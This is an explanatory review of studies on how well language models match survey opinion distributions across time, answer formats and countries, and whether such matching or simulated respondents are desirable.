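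Answers also depend on how a question is designed. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) cites Schuman and Presser's finding that small changes in wording or answer format can substantially change the attitudes people report. Some questions combine two claims. One item in the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) asks whether we worry too much about the environment's future and too little about today's prices and jobs. Someone who thinks both deserve more worry has no good answer.

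Question order also affects answers. A respondent who has just answered ten questions about unemployment may be thinking about money when asked about prices. The model is usually given each question alone, so it has to match answers that may depend on earlier questions missing from its prompt.

### When did people answer?

In France, agreement with the ISSP statement about the environment and jobs fell from 46.5% of respondents in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. The example comes from *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), which collected 10,360 cases of the same question asked in the same country in two different years. The data cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, with survey weights applied and at least 500 respondents for each question.

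About a quarter of the pairs were stable (a normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.03 or less), and about a fifth changed by 0.10 or more. Two samples of 500 from an unchanged population would differ by about 0.02 on the prices question, so some of the smaller changes are probably noise, but the larger ones can't be. In Bangladesh, the share who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. A model that perfectly matched the 1996 survey would have a distance of 0.25 from the 2018 one, more than twice the error of the untrained model in the running example.

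"Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion shifted, so a reward based on each country's most common answer, like CultureRL's, would often not reflect the change at all.

Saha and colleagues then asked six language models, including GPT-5.4, to write the distribution of answers for each year. To avoid penalising models for not knowing a country, they kept only the three-quarters of country-question combinations that each model predicted best. Even so, in 80% to 87% of the pairs with at least a moderate shift, a model's forecasts for both years were closer to the same one of the two surveys. Naming the year in the prompt made forecasts worse about as often as it made them better. When models did predict a change, it was usually too small.

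When the prompt gave no year, the forecast was closest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that models often describe earlier attitudes. This is weak evidence, because many questions have three or more survey years, and a forecast that matched one of them at random would match the newest less than half the time.

None of these models were trained with survey-based rewards. Such training could make the problem worse by tying the model to the year of its targets, or it could help if the prompts named the year and the targets came from several survey waves. Neither possibility seems to have been tested.

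### Does a match on multiple choice carry over to free text?

Survey rewards nearly always score a choice among fixed options or a forecast of such choices, but people rarely ask chat models multiple-choice questions. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 158 gender-related questions from OpinionQA. The models answered by choosing an option, by rating their agreement with a statement, or in free text that another language model sorted into the original options.

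The answer format changed which model looked most like the public. Mistral 7B was the closest to the survey with multiple choice and free text, and the furthest from it with agreement ratings. Gemma 12B showed the reverse pattern.

This is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because the rating format measures something different. The researchers turned each option into a statement, averaged the model's agreement with it, and rescaled the averages to add up to one. If a model's average agreement with the four options of the prices question were 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the result would be (0.19, 0.22, 0.33, 0.26). Its total variation distance from the survey would be only 0.11, even though the model hadn't estimated how many people hold any of these views. Multiple choice and free text are easier to compare. The same model did best in both, and two of the three models had similar Jensen-Shannon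 distances in both.

The results were less reassuring on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. Mistral was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice but the least biased in free text, partly because models more often avoided a definite answer when they could write freely. A model trained to match a survey by choosing letters might likewise decline to give an opinion in conversation, and its multiple-choice score wouldn't show this.

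Khan and colleagues found that models' answers can change substantially even between multiple-choice formats. They gave five large models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversing the order of the options and asking for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

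The models answered at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable option. If a model's probabilities for two options go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, its answer changes even though its distribution hardly does. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against judging a model by single answers than against judging it by distributions.

A similar problem affects their test of whether prompts can make a model answer like people from a given country. Even with optimised prompts, models were on average 1.94 times as far from the human data as countries were from each other. But GlobalOpinionQA contains only national totals, so the test compares a model's single answer to each question with a summary of thousands of people's answers. A single person from Japan would probably also be far from every national average.

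To measure something closer to behaviour, Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking the model to rate as a career coach instead of a hiring manager or applicant also changed some of them. These results show the ratings are unstable, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model's survey answers predict its hiring decisions. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid.

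Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, however, report in *Break the Checkbox* that models matched cultural survey data better when they answered in free text than when they were forced to choose an option.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that survey information can carry over to free text. The researchers used answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. The released dataset has about 500,000 of these comparisons, from 100 people in each of 20 countries. They then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries to prefer the fitting responses.

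The test used GLOBE, a different framework that scores countries on nine cultural dimensions, based on a survey of managers. Each model answered 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to pay equal bonuses or reward the best performers, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. Training reduced the error between the models' average scores and the target country's by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. The survey data contributed something that generic personas didn't, since for India, training examples built from survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the same number built from invented personas.

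In a human evaluation, 104 people judged which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. The estimated chance that they chose the trained model over the original was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The result for Brazil was not significantly above 50%. The researchers had picked the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

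However, the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, so much of the improvement may be a shift that all five models share. The test also compares average scores, which can be right even if the model never expresses a minority view. Because the training data were open-ended dilemmas, *PLURAL* doesn't show that a model trained to choose option letters would also behave differently in conversation. It would be easy to test this on any of the reward-trained models.

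### Should a model match a population at all?

One reason to match a population's distribution of answers is that a single answer doesn't show how divided people are. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* gives the example of a Pew question on which 54.8% of respondents said belief in God was important for being a good and moral person and 45.2% said it wasn't. A model that always gave the majority answer wouldn't show that the country is almost evenly divided. Somebody planning a public health campaign or a change in the law may need to know about this kind of division.

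Critics reply that a view can be common without being correct. If a chat model answers this question as its own opinion, matching the survey means telling about 55% of users that belief is important and the rest that it isn't. Each user sees only one answer and can't tell that it was drawn from a distribution, so they don't see the disagreement that justified matching the survey.

This is a good objection to adopting a population's opinions, but it mostly doesn't apply to predicting them. "About 55% of Americans say that it is important" is a factual claim, and users can accept it without changing their own view. A written distribution is clearly a prediction, while a sampled answer could also be read as the model's own opinion unless the prompt specifies whose answer the model is simulating.

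Models also respond differently to the two tasks. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt said the user came from the country, another told the model to answer as a person from there, and a third asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the country's distribution, compared with an English prompt that named no country.

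| Reduction in distance | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The prediction prompt worked best for three of the four models, though Gemini gave a usable answer to it only 79% of the time. The distances were still 0.27 to 0.29, partly because the study compares one answer with a whole distribution. On the prices question, even the best single answer would have a normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.23. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match is desirable.

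The difference between the two aims is especially important when survey answers are prejudiced. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, *PLURAL* includes training examples that defend that position. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues included these examples deliberately, and leave it to others to decide how to use them. Training barely changed the models' scores on gender equality, perhaps because it conflicted with their earlier safety training. A model used to forecast opinion should reproduce prejudiced views accurately, since a forecast that understates prejudice is little use to anyone trying to measure or reduce it. There is no comparable reason for a model that gives career advice to reproduce them.

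Matching can also turn national averages into stereotypes. If a model treats every Indian user as holding the most common Indian views, it will be wrong about many of them. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues point out that ignoring national differences is a problem too, because everybody then gets much the same (often Western) values. Reporting the full distribution helps, because it shows when, for example, 40% of a country doesn't share the majority view. But it doesn't show what a particular user believes, and asking the user seems better than guessing.

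The last objection is that simulated respondents could replace the people they are meant to represent. The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* raises this objection because surveys are a way for decision makers to listen to the people their decisions affect. Even a perfect forecast would leave those people out. Pew doesn't simulate public opinion with AI, according to the news report *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

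The results of a simulated survey can also depend on the researcher's settings, such as the choice of model and the format of the prompt. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated part of a well-known simulation study with 66 reasonable combinations of settings. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Without human data, a researcher who has replaced the respondents with a model can't find out which settings work, and could choose the ones that give the most convenient result.

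The usual reply is that a simulation can support a survey without replacing it. In the Baltimore study, Bafna and colleagues aimed to help survey designers choose which questions to ask. The model's ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the residents' ranking, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines built from the previous year's answers. That is good enough to flag a question that nearly everyone will answer the same way, but not to report the predictions as results. For example, the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, but only 37.5% said they had.

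This division of labour seems right for now. A new poll is most useful when opinion has changed, and the *ChronoCulture* results suggest that a model's forecast is least reliable then.
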